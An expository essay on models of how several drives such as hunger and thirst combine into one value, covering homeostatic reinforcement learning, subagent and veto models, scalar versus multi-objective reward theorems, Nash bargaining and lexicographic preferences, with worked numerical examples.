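She switches from food to water and back, and then stops, though the function never changes. The function assigns a number to each condition of her body, and a meal is worth less when her deficit is smaller. An observer who saw only her actions might think that her priorities had reversed twice. The negative gains come from overshooting. Another full drink at the end would take her from 1 unit below the right level to 2 units above it.

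The squared function is still a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on each squared deficit, but the weights on the amounts consumed are no longer fixed. Removing 3 units from a deficit of d gains d² − (d − 3)² = 6d − 9, or 2d − 3 per unit. At the start, a unit of food is therefore worth 9 and a unit of water 5. After the first meal, the values are 3 and 5. Her behaviour fits fixed weights on curved scores and shifting weights on plain amounts equally well.

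### Distance from a set point

The most developed model of this kind comes from two neuroscientists. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition as a list of bodily variables such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point, the level at which the body tries to keep it. If hᵢ is the current level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the animal's total drive is

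D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

Here "drive" (D) means the combined pressure from all the animal's needs. It is calculated by raising each deviation to the power n, adding the results, and taking the m-th root of the total. In this formula n is an exponent, no longer the number of drives. The reward from eating or drinking is the amount by which it lowers D.

The two exponents do different jobs. The power n makes a large deviation count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The root compresses the total, and it makes the value of relieving one need depend on the others. Without the root, when m = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum, and with n = 2 it is the sum of squared deficits from the example. If n and m are equal, an animal with only one need values each unit of relief the same until it reaches the set point, so satiation disappears. (The paper describes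 m = n = 1 as the case of ordinary straight-line distance, but this is a slip: that case is m = n = 2.)

Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume n > m > 1, and they show that four familiar patterns follow for an animal below its set points. Larger portions are more rewarding, the same portion is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, the animal avoids risk, and a strong need reduces the value of satisfying an unrelated one. For the effects of portion size and hunger, they cite experiments in which rats had to work harder for each successive reward. The rats kept going longer for bigger rewards and when they were hungrier. For the effect of one need on another, they point out that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

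A sum can't produce that last pattern. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, a drink that reduces a water deficit from 4 to 1 lowers D from 16 to 1 if the animal has no food deficit, a reward of 15. If the animal also has a food deficit of 6, the same drink lowers D only from about 39.4 to 36.0, a reward of about 3.4. With summed squares, the reward is 15 in both cases.

Taking a root never changes which of two totals is larger, so in a single choice between sure outcomes, the animal with n = 4 and m = 2 picks what an animal that just added fourth powers would pick. The root matters if the theorist wants to emulate behavior that depends on the size of a reward as well as its rank. Suppose that getting the drink takes effort worth 5. The animal that isn't hungry will make the effort, because the drink is worth 15 to it, but the hungry one won't, because the drink is worth only 3.4. An observer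 who only ever offered free food and free water couldn't tell that the drives interact.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted (counted for less), thereby minimises its total deviation over time, discounted in the same way. This result depends on the discounting. In the food-and-water example, the gains of 27, 15 and 9 add up to 51, the fall from 52 to 1. If she drank first and then ate twice, the gains would be 15, 27 and 9, which also add up to 51. Without discounting, the order would not affect the total, and a roundabout route through near-starvation would score as well as a direct one. With discounting, she does best to relieve the larger deficit first.

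Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend this approach to goals such as financial stability and moral worth, and use a simpler version of the formula to show what the exponent does. They use the same exponent k for both the power and the root. With k = 1, a person is indifferent between a mixed bundle and a single good that relieves the same total deficit, while a larger k makes her prefer mixtures. In the soup example, if she starts 10 units short of both food and water, bread leaves her with deficits of 0 and 10, and soup leaves her with 6 and 6. With k = 1 the distance is the sum of the deficits, which is 10 for bread and 12 for soup, so bread is better. With k = 2 the distances are 10 and about 8.5, so soup is better. As k grows without limit, the distance approaches the larger of the two deficits, so the same formula also yields the rule that only the worse-served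 drive counts, which no sum can express.

Juechems tested whether people can balance two goods in this way. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices gave about equal weight to the imbalance in their zoo and the sizes of the offers. The result isn't strong evidence about hunger and thirst, because the experimenters paid people to attend to the scarcer animal. Juechems and Summerfield also caution that the animals were ultimately a way of earning money.

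Distance from a set point alone also fails to explain some animal behaviour. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal uses taste to judge what food and drink will do for it, so a misleading taste produces a misleading reward. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but had no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full. A theorist could follow the containment argument and add a separate score for taste, which would improve the fit but add another weight to measure.

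It is an open question whether any brain computes D. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the model to animals' appetite for salt, does not settle how anyone might observe the drive function. Experimenters have found hints that the brain encodes the body's internal state, but it isn't clear whether the signals they found represent the state itself or the drive function calculated from it.

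### Needs that move the weights

In a 2002 chapter, Jerome Busemeyer, James Townsend and Julie Stout extended decision field theory so that a person's needs change the weights on the attributes of her options. In decision field theory, her attention moves back and forth among these attributes, and her preference builds up until one option reaches a threshold. The weight of an attribute reflects how much attention it gets. In the extended theory, going without food raises the weight on whatever would relieve hunger, and eating lowers it again.

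A bare version of the idea sets each weight equal to the current deficit. In the example, a meal is then worth 6 × 3 = 18 and a drink 4 × 3 = 12. After the meal, another meal is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and a drink is still worth 12, so she drinks. This is the same switch as before because the weights are proportional to the slopes of a fixed curve, the squared function, whose slope at a deficit of d is 2d. The full theory predicts probabilities of choice because attention wanders, so someone with the same needs on two evenings may choose differently.

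Shifting weights don't always come from a fixed function. Suppose thirst makes food less appealing, but hunger doesn't affect the appeal of water. Let a meal be worth three times the food deficit minus the water deficit, and a drink three times the water deficit. Starting from a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 4, eating first gains 18 − 4 = 14 and then drinking gains 12, for a total of 26. Drinking first gains 12 and then eating gains 18 − 1 = 17, for a total of 29. Both orders end with deficits of 3 and 1, so the totals would be equal if the gains were differences in a single function of bodily condition. They aren't equal, so no such function exists. Shifting weights can be the slopes of one function only if an extra unit of thirst changes the value of food by as much as an extra unit of hunger changes the value of water.

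### Competition between urges

Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, a computer model of the mind based on the work of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, weights its drives but doesn't add them together when it selects a goal. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) defines a drive as a bodily or mental demand together with an urge, a signal of how far the demand is from its target. The demands include physical ones (food, water and bodily integrity), social ones (affiliation and legitimacy) and cognitive ones (competence, reduced uncertainty and aesthetics). Every goal the agent pursues must serve at least one demand.

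In later versions of MicroPsi, each need has a fixed weight, and its urge is that weight times the square of the shortfall. If a shortfall of 1 means being completely out of food or water, and both weights are 1, an agent missing 6 of 10 units of food and 4 of 10 units of water has urges of 0.36 for food and 0.16 for water. A meal that restores 3 units of food lowers the food urge to 0.09, so the urge for water is now stronger. So far, the agent behaves like the one with squared deficits.

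The models differ in how they handle acts that serve several drives. Bach has the agent act on the strongest urge, after allowing for opportunity and the chance of success, with a selection threshold to limit switching. Suppose the woman on her walk has a food urge of 0.36 and urges of 0.25 each for water and company, and that the friend is offering tea but nothing to eat. If the urges were added, she would go to the friend's house, which would score 0.50 against 0.36 for the bakery. Under MicroPsi's rule she goes to the bakery, because food is the strongest single urge and the other two are not combined.

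A single function can easily express this rule. Each option's value is the strength of the strongest urge it would satisfy, multiplied by the chance of success, and the option with the highest value is chosen. This function isn't a sum, because a second urge adds nothing to an option's value while it is weaker than the first, and replaces the first in the calculation once it is stronger.

### Where fixed weights stop working

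These models all represent the strengths of drives as numbers, and four of the five patterns below fit a single function of the drives' current levels. They differ in how much of the weighted sum they preserve.

| How the drives combine | Does one function of their present levels fit? | Do fixed weights fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of relief always counts the same | Yes | Yes, on plain amounts |
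| Each drive satiates independently of the others | Yes | Yes, on curved scores such as squared deficits |
| A strong need reduces the value of relieving another, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model | Yes | Only for ranking sure outcomes |
| The strongest urge decides alone, as in MicroPsi | Yes | No |
| The total gain depends on the order of the acts | No | No |

Satiation alone rules out fixed weights on plain amounts. Nearly every bodily drive satiates, so those weights are unlikely to describe an animal for longer than a moment. Curved scores fix this by adding only one curve per drive, which an experimenter can measure by varying that drive and holding the rest constant. Interaction between drives is a more serious problem, because the experimenter must vary the drives together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have proved a related limit for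 agents that learn from rewards at each step. One such reward can replace several only if a weighted sum of them would do as well.

For the last row, a theorist could still let utility depend on the order in which the person ate and drank. This would be reasonable when people care about the order, as they do with soup and cake, but otherwise the theorist would be using the sharpshooter function again.

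## Conflicts that fixed weights handle badly

Dry bread, water and a bowl of soup scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for hunger and thirst, and no weighted sum of those scores ranked the soup first. When the scores measured amounts of food and water, it helped to curve them so that each extra unit counted for less. If they instead measure how well each option satisfies each drive, they already include that curve. An agent that prioritizes its least satisfied drive would still choose the soup, because the soup scores 4 on both drives while each alternative scores 0 on one.

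Economists know both rules from arguments about whole societies. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) associates adding up everyone's utility with Jeremy Bentham and judging a society by its worst-off member with John Rawls.

### A dent between two extremes

Adjusting the weights never makes the agent choose the soup as a compromise. The agent takes the bread when hunger has 51 per cent of the weight and the water when it has 49 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, the bread and water each score 5 and the soup scores 4.

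A different soup that scores h for hunger and t for thirst comes first under some weights exactly when h + t is more than 10. A soup at (6, 5) wins under equal weights, but one at (7, 2) never wins under any weights, although neither bread nor water beats it on both drives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the general case in *Scalar reward is not enough*. The Pareto front is the set of options that nobody can improve on for one objective without losing on another. No linear weighting ranks an option first if it lies where the front bends inwards.

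### Tossing a coin for bread or water

A defender of weights can reply that the soup is a poor choice anyway, since a coin toss between bread and water gives each drive 5 points on average, and the soup gives each only 4. This can be a good reply over many evenings. Five evenings of bread and five of water give each drive 50 points, while ten evenings of soup give each 40. If tonight's bread makes up for last night's lack of it, choosing the soup loses two points an evening across the two drives.

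It is a bad reply if each evening has to be bearable by itself. The coin lands once, so the woman goes to bed either very hungry or very thirsty, and the average of 5 doesn't describe either evening.

"Guard the worst-off drive" is therefore ambiguous. If she averages each drive's score and then takes the lower average, the toss beats the soup 5 to 4. If she takes the lower score on each possible evening and then averages, the soup wins 4 to 0. The second method gives an ordinary utility function, though not a weighted sum of the two scores. The first doesn't give a utility function, because she would prefer the toss to either bread or water, and a lottery's expected utility can't be higher than the utility of its best outcome.

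The same issue comes up with a single objective. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5.

### What one reward can express

Skalse and Abate asked when a single reward can replace several in reinforcement learning. In their setting, an agent moves between states, and each action gives it a separate reward for each objective. A policy determines what the agent does in each state, and it has an expected total reward for each objective, with later rewards discounted. A multi-objective aim is any rule that ranks policies by those expected totals.

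Their main theorem covers replacing the original rewards with a single reward while keeping the same states, actions and discount rate. If the single reward ranks every policy as the aim does, then some fixed weighting of the original rewards gives the same ranking. So no such single reward can express an aim that isn't equivalent to a linear weighting.

The proof starts from the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The expected total for any reward, including the replacement, is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Since the aim depends only on the original totals, the replacement's total can't change unless at least one of them does. A linear function of the counts with this property has to be a weighted sum of the original totals. Skalse and Abate present the result as a version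 of Harsanyi's theorem that requires only the lotteries a policy can produce.

They apply it to four aims, shown here for hunger and thirst:

| Aim | Why a fixed rate of exchange fails | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for thirst | No amount of food makes up for any loss of water | The hunger reward never varies between policies, or ranks them exactly as the thirst reward does or in exactly the reverse order |
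| The best worst total | The drive that counts changes when the other falls behind | One drive's total is never higher than the other's |
| The most thresholds met | A gain counts only if it carries a total over its threshold | No policy makes a difference to whether a total reaches its threshold |
| The most food, subject to a minimum of water | Water counts for everything below the minimum and for nothing above it | Every policy meets the minimum, or none does, or both rewards rank policies alike |

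This all concerns reproducing the whole ranking of policies. Reproducing only the best policy is easy if it picks one definite action in each state. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other is enough, much as in Shah's construction. Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem "rather trivial". They ask for the whole ranking because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide it among worse ones. For example, a reward of 1 for taking the soup and 0 for everything else gives bread the same score as no supper, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them when the soup has run out.

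Some aims are also best met by mixing actions. Suppose only bread and water are on offer, and the woman wants as much relief from hunger as possible while keeping an average thirst score of at least 3. She should eat bread on seven evenings in ten and drink water on the other three, which gives average scores of 7 for hunger and 3 for thirst. With equal weights, this mixture totals 10, but so does eating bread every evening. No weights make the mixture the only best policy, because a mixture's total is the average of the totals of its parts.

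### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues are much more optimistic about single rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. Reward in their account is one number at each moment, which they write can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. One of them, Richard Sutton, had gone further in 2015 when, according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, he responded to a talk on the subject by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

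Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single number can carry a linear weighting. They object that a linear weighting misses options where the trade-off curve bends inward, and that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of the single-reward problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists cover it, but the reverse doesn't hold. This is true of the rewards the agent receives, but the agent still has to do one thing at a time, and a list of rewards doesn't determine what to do until someone adds a rule for combining them.

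Learning from a single combined reward works badly when needs change. An agent that has learned separately what each action does for hunger and for thirst can change its behaviour as soon as their importance changes, while one that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again. Separate learning therefore helps any animal whose needs shift over an afternoon, even if it adds the two effects together each time it acts.

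Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, noting that salt by itself triggers taste receptors, internal signals related to ingestion, and detectors of blood concentration. But a brain could add these three signals together, so having several of them is weak evidence about how they combine.

A single reward has more trouble with drives that work on different timescales. Vamplew and colleagues note that pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Suppose relief from pain loses half its value with each hour of delay, and food loses a tenth. Relief worth 10 now beats a meal worth 6 now, but if both are an hour away, the relief is worth 5 and the meal 5.4. At noon the woman would therefore plan to eat at one o'clock, but at one o'clock she would choose the relief, even though the two drives have equal weights throughout. A single reward with a single discount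 rate can't reproduce this switch, because an hour's delay would shrink both values in the same proportion. Skalse and Abate, who assume one rate for all rewards, credit Silviu Pitis and colleagues with showing that a sum of rewards with different rates can have a best policy that changes over time.

Skalse and Abate's theorem holds the set of states fixed, whereas Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so the theorem doesn't refute them. They also grant that a designer can induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. They hypothesise that abilities such as perception and memory will arise from the pursuit of many different simple rewards. This could correctly explain how a squirrel becomes intelligent and still leave open whether its hunger and fear combine as a weighted sum.

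### Keeping count of the past

The obvious fix is to include more information in the state. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between one unit of one reward and one unit of another, and wants the lower of its two totals to be as high as possible. Its best choice may depend on how much of each reward it has already received, so the state needs to include those totals.

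Suppose the woman is at a table and takes either a bite or a sip each minute for ten minutes. She wants the lower of the two counts to be as high as possible at the end. If the state is only "at the table", any rule that depends only on the state must treat every minute alike. Always biting leaves her with no sips. Tossing a coin each minute gives five of each on average, but the lower count averages only about 3.8 because one count usually gets ahead. If the state includes both counts, a reward of 1 whenever the lower count rises is enough to represent her goal. She can maximise the total reward by taking whichever she has had less of, which gives her five bites and five sips.

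Curved totals need the same repair. Suppose a snack is worth 4 and she cares about the square root of her total. Her first snack adds 2, and the second adds only about 0.8, since the square root of 8 is about 2.8. A fixed reward per snack can't produce these totals. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable courses of events the same way, their totals can differ only in unit and zero point. (The proof assumes that each step of delay removes no more than half of a reward's value.) They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can have only one past. There, a designer could write any curve into the reward, but would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer induce the same behaviour in a different one.

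The repair multiplies the number of states. Two counters that each run from 0 to 10 have 121 combinations of values, and five have 161,051. A learner has to find out what to do in each combination or work out which ones it can treat alike. If the state includes the whole past, the sharpshooter function is available again.

For bodily drives, part of the repair is already in place, because a model whose states include current food and water deficits doesn't need a separate count of meals. This lets Keramati and Gutkin's model use a single reward even though an animal's needs interact. The theorem is more of a problem for models that leave the body's condition out of the state, or for motives such as friendship, where the relevant history may be two weeks of unanswered messages.

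Adding more history to the utility function also doesn't help when someone averages each drive's satisfaction over the possible outcomes before combining the drives. Her preference for a coin toss between bread and water over getting either one for certain isn't about anything that happens on a particular evening, so recording more about the evening can't capture it.

Fear is also hard to capture with fixed weights, because it often concerns what could happen. A hiker may want always to be able to reach water within an hour, whether or not she drinks any. Skalse and Abate call such aims modal. They prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal aim in any one environment, but that no single reward can do so in every environment unless the aim doesn't actually depend on what is possible. On a given map, a designer could reward the hiker for staying near a spring. If the spring dried up,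 the same reward would still keep her there, even if the nearest water was now more than an hour away.

### Drives with vetoes

The rules so far can compare any two options. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. If it has a pepperoni or mushroom pizza, it won't swap it for the other. It would swap either for a pizza with both toppings, and would swap plain cheese for any of the three. Nobody can drain the agent's money through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a series of swaps that leads back to the pizza it started with.

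An agent can refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, without being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would make either swap for an extra penny, but Wentworth's agent may refuse both. He explains it as a committee of two subagents, parts of the agent with their own utility functions. One scores only pepperoni and the other only mushroom, and the agent accepts a change only if it lowers neither score.

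If hunger and thirst can each veto a trade, the woman keeps whatever she has. If she is holding the soup, she keeps it, because bread would lower her thirst score and water would lower her hunger score. Under a weighted sum, she would always give up the soup for bread or water. But if she is holding the bread, she refuses the soup, because it would lower her hunger score from 10 to 4. Vetoes therefore protect a compromise she already has but don't help her reach one. If she starts with nothing, bread and water are both improvements, so she ends up with whichever someone offers first.

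Wentworth shows that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. Mathematicians call the number of members in the smallest such committee the ordering's order dimension. The result extends to preferences that depend on how the agent got where it is. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A theorist can split "New York" into two states, one for each route, and then find a committee for the enlarged set. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations.

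An early reader worried that this proves too much, because people who think of the mind as made of subagents usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps but no cycles. The ten destinations used earlier show roughly how much the hypothesis excludes. If the woman may also leave a pair unranked, each of the 45 pairs has three possible results, which gives about 3 × 10²¹ patterns. Committees can produce about 6.6 trillion of these, or roughly one in 450 million, so the hypothesis could easily turn out false. But it allows nearly two million times as many patterns as a single utility function without ties, which can produce 3,628,800.

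The worry about mechanism is harder to answer. The committee's members are calculated from the agent's preferences, and nothing in the calculation ensures that they correspond to drives such as hunger and thirst. Finding them from choices alone is also difficult. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that computing the smallest possible number of objectives for a finite set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. They assume that the number is known in advance.

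To learn objectives from people's comparisons, Drago and colleagues let a person give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers often discard comparisons that a person can't decide, but this model treats "incomparable" as a rational answer that shows where the objectives conflict. Suppose bread beats water by 10 on hunger and loses by 10 on thirst. The differences add up to 0, as they do for two identical loaves, so a model with one utility treats both pairs as ties. In Drago and colleagues' model, the spread between the differences makes "incomparable" more likely for bread and water, while "equally good" is the more likely answer for the loaves. The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want gives a convex fitting problem, so a standard method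 that improves its estimate step by step may settle on one that isn't the best.

### A contract between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that an agent with vetoes can do better by its own standards if it fills in its missing preferences. Their example has two people, David and John, who must share a pizza, and it gives them these utilities:

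| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Treating the unranked pairs as ties would contradict that shared preference, because if mushroom equals anchovy and anchovy equals pepperoni, then mushroom equals pepperoni.

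Suppose that on half the evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes they never trade, and David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both agree to give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David then averages 2.5 and John 2.

This depends on the two offers being equally common. If pepperoni is offered on three evenings in four, the full agreement lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The essay's solution is to make the contract random. John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his with probability one third. They now have anchovy as often as before, and one evening in four changes from mushroom to pepperoni. Both gain 0.25.

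Any probability between one sixth and two thirds, not just one third, leaves both of them better off than having no contract. Fixed weights can't choose among these values, which is a milder form of the soup problem. The possible compromises lie on a straight line, so either they all score the same or the highest score is at one end. They score the same with a weight of 2 on David's utility and 1 on John's. With any other weights, the best contract leaves one person worse off than he was with the vetoes.

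*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weak points in its own argument. John and David may not find a contract they both like unless they have the same expectations about future offers. They also have to think far ahead when they sign the contract, but consider only the next pizza when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept anchovy in order to exchange it for pepperoni later, without ever deciding how anchovy compares with pepperoni or with the pizza they gave up.

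Hunger and thirst can't make a contract with each other. The essay suggests that a designer or evolution might set an agent's preferences in advance, which is more plausible for an animal, and a person can make a rule for herself about when to eat before seeing friends. But evolution adapts preferences to choices that were common in the past, and a rate of exchange between drives that suited those choices may suit present ones badly. The argument gives a reason to expect fewer vetoes in an agent that has had time to adapt, but the terms of the settlement still depend on bargaining.

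### Multiplying the scores

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Under it, in the pizza case with pepperoni on offer three evenings in four, David should give up his veto with a probability of five twelfths. He then gains about 0.19 and John about 0.38.

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. One of these is Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the share of her money that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth.

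If the woman multiplies her hunger and thirst scores, the soup gets 16, while bread and water each get 0. An option that scores zero on any drive gets a total of zero, but above zero, a large enough gain on one drive can make up for a loss on another. When outcomes are certain and no score is zero, logarithms turn this product, like Hull's, into a sum of curved scores.

Multiplying also removes the need to fix the units. If hunger scores ran from 0 to 100, every product would be ten times as large and the ranking wouldn't change. But the zero point matters, which it doesn't in a weighted sum. Adding 10 to every hunger score leaves bread at 20 × 0 = 0 but raises water to 10 × 10 = 100 and the soup to 14 × 4 = 56, so water wins. In a negotiation, the zero point is what each side gets if the talks fail. It is less clear what the zero point should be for hunger and thirst.

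With lotteries, the order of the steps matters again. Nash's method averages each party's utility before multiplying, so the coin toss between bread and water gets 5 × 5 = 25 and beats the soup. Averaging first violates independence, the rule that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options should not change which one is preferred. Suppose the bakery scores 9 for hunger and 1 for friendship, for a product of 9, and the friend's house scores 2 and 6, for a product of 12, so the woman prefers the friend's house. Now suppose there is an even chance that the friend is already waiting at her door, in which case she will stay in and the scores will be 0 and 10. If she plans to go to the bakery otherwise, the averages are 4.5 and 5.5, and the product is 24.75. If she plans to go to the friend's house otherwise, the averages are 1 and 8, and the product is 8, so she now prefers the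 bakery.

A defender could call this fair because her desire for friendship is satisfied so well if the friend is at the door that the plan should favor hunger if the friend is not. But if she gets home and nobody is there, the chance that her friend would be there has not helped satisfy that desire, and if she chose again, she would go to the friend's house. She must then either keep to a plan she would no longer make or accept a loss to change it.

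*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that economies may break independence in a similar way, an idea it credits to Garrabrant. Someone who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, that person has less money and so less influence over what the economy produces. The chance of the event has therefore changed what the economy produces even though the event didn't happen. For a person's drives to work like this, a drive would have to use up its influence by preparing for things. A woman who fears storms makes some effort to pack a raincoat, but if the day stays dry, her fear can affect her next decision as much as if she hadn't packed it.

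## Why no single number can express strict priority

Under strict priority, no gain on a lower goal makes up for any loss on a higher one, so there is no exchange rate between goals for a weight to express. If each option is a list of scores with the most important goal first, option a ranks above option b when, for some position k, a₁ = b₁, …, aₖ₋₁ = bₖ₋₁ and aₖ > bₖ. If the woman on her walk puts thirst first, hunger second and friendship third, she ranks the fountain (9, 0, 0) highest, then the friend's house (3, 2, 9), then the bakery (2, 8, 0).

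A utility function can represent a strict priority ranking of finitely many options, as it can any consistent ranking of them. This can fail when the higher goal varies continuously.

### A gap for every amount of water

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no utility function represents strict priority between continuously varying goods. Suppose the woman can have any amount of water from 0 to 1 litre, with or without a bread roll, and water comes first. Suppose also that some function U gives each combination a real number, with higher numbers for the combinations she prefers.

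1. For any given amount of water, she would rather have the roll than not. U(half a litre, roll) is therefore higher than U(half a litre, no roll), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
2. More water always wins, so U(0.6 litres, no roll) is higher than U(0.5 litres, roll). The whole gap for 0.6 litres lies above the whole gap for 0.5 litres, and in general no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap on the number line, however narrow, contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Pick one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, every amount of water gets a fraction of its own.
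4. Fractions can all go on one endless numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that the amounts between 0 and 1 litre can't, because there are too many of them. There aren't enough fractions to go round, so U doesn't exist.

The proof holds however irregular U is, and it needs only two levels of the lower goal. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that a square has exactly as many points as a line, so each combination of water and bread could have its own number. But no way of assigning the numbers puts all the combinations in the right order.

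A ranking has a utility function exactly when there is a numbered list of options, possibly infinite, such that whenever one option is preferred to another, something on the list lies between them or ties with one of them. If someone cared only about water, the amounts that can be written as fractions of a litre would be enough. But if she also uses rolls to break ties, nothing lies between half a litre without a roll and half a litre with one. The same is true at every amount of water, so the list would need an entry for each amount, and no numbered list can include them all. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, generalises this condition but doubts that having a utility function is a good test of whether a preference is simple. In 1960 John Chipman showed that an ordered list of utility functions can represent any complete and transitive preference, where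 the first function that separates two options decides between them. The list may have to be very long, but here it has two entries, litres and rolls. Mandler instead counts the yes-or-no criteria needed to reproduce a ranking, and by that measure strict priority is concise even though it has no utility function.

### Giving up continuity

Debreu's argument concerns outcomes that are certain. When the options are lotteries, strict priority conflicts with continuity, the axiom that made it possible to measure the friend's house at 0.3 on a scale from the fountain to the bakery.

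Shakerinava and colleagues isolate the conflict with an axiom they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery with the slightest chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. Suppose the short cut to the bakery crosses a railway line. The woman prefers the bakery to the fountain, and the fountain to being hit by a train. Continuity requires some probability of reaching the bakery, rather than being hit, at which she is indifferent between the crossing and a safe trip to the fountain. But she prefers the crossing if that probability is 1 and the fountain if it is anything less, even 0.999999, so no probability makes her indifferent.

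Three outcomes are enough to create this problem. If each were certain, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 could rank them, but lotteries over them supply the continuous range that Debreu's argument needs. At every probability of survival above zero, she would rather be heading for the bakery than the fountain, but any increase in that probability outweighs this preference. Survival therefore corresponds to the water, and the bakery to the roll. No real-valued function can rank these lotteries correctly, whether or not it takes expected values.

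Hausner's 1954 theorem shows that a list of utilities can represent preferences over lotteries that are complete, transitive and independent, even if they are not continuous. To compare two lotteries, the agent takes the expected value of each utility and compares the resulting lists in order of priority. Ordinary expected utility is the special case of a list with one entry, and continuity guarantees that one entry is enough. Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite list, but Nakamura (2000) points out in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that Hausner's axioms in general give an infinitely long one. The list is finite if the space of options has finitely many dimensions, as it does for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.

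The theorem implies that a person who violates continuity but keeps the other three axioms must have strict priorities somewhere in her preferences. If she wants a softer priority, such as thirst that nearly always comes first but can be outweighed by an enormous gain elsewhere, she has to use ordinary weights or give up another axiom.

The lower utilities on such a list are also less definite than an ordinary utility function. If two options score (9, 0) and (3, 8) for thirst and hunger, adding ten times the thirst score to the hunger score gives (9, 90) and (3, 38). Doing this to every option changes none of her choices, because she compares hunger scores only when thirst is tied, and tied options gain the same amount. So we can't tell from her choices how her hunger on a day when she is parched compares with her hunger on a day when she isn't. Adding the hunger score to the thirst score,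 however, would change the ranking.

### One number for disaster and one for everything else

Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that Safety First fixes it at two if continuity still holds among the safe lotteries. Each safe outcome gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery with probability s of staying safe has the expected pair (s − 1, s × the average utility of its safe outcomes). The first entry is minus the probability of disaster.

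Suppose the railway crossing carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. With the totals from the original table, the bakery comes to (−0.001, 27.972) and the fountain, by a safe road, to (0, 18). She goes to the fountain. If the way to the fountain crossed a line just as dangerous, it would come to (−0.001, 17.982) and she would choose the bakery. (Whether anyone ought to give up so much for so small a risk is a separate matter.)

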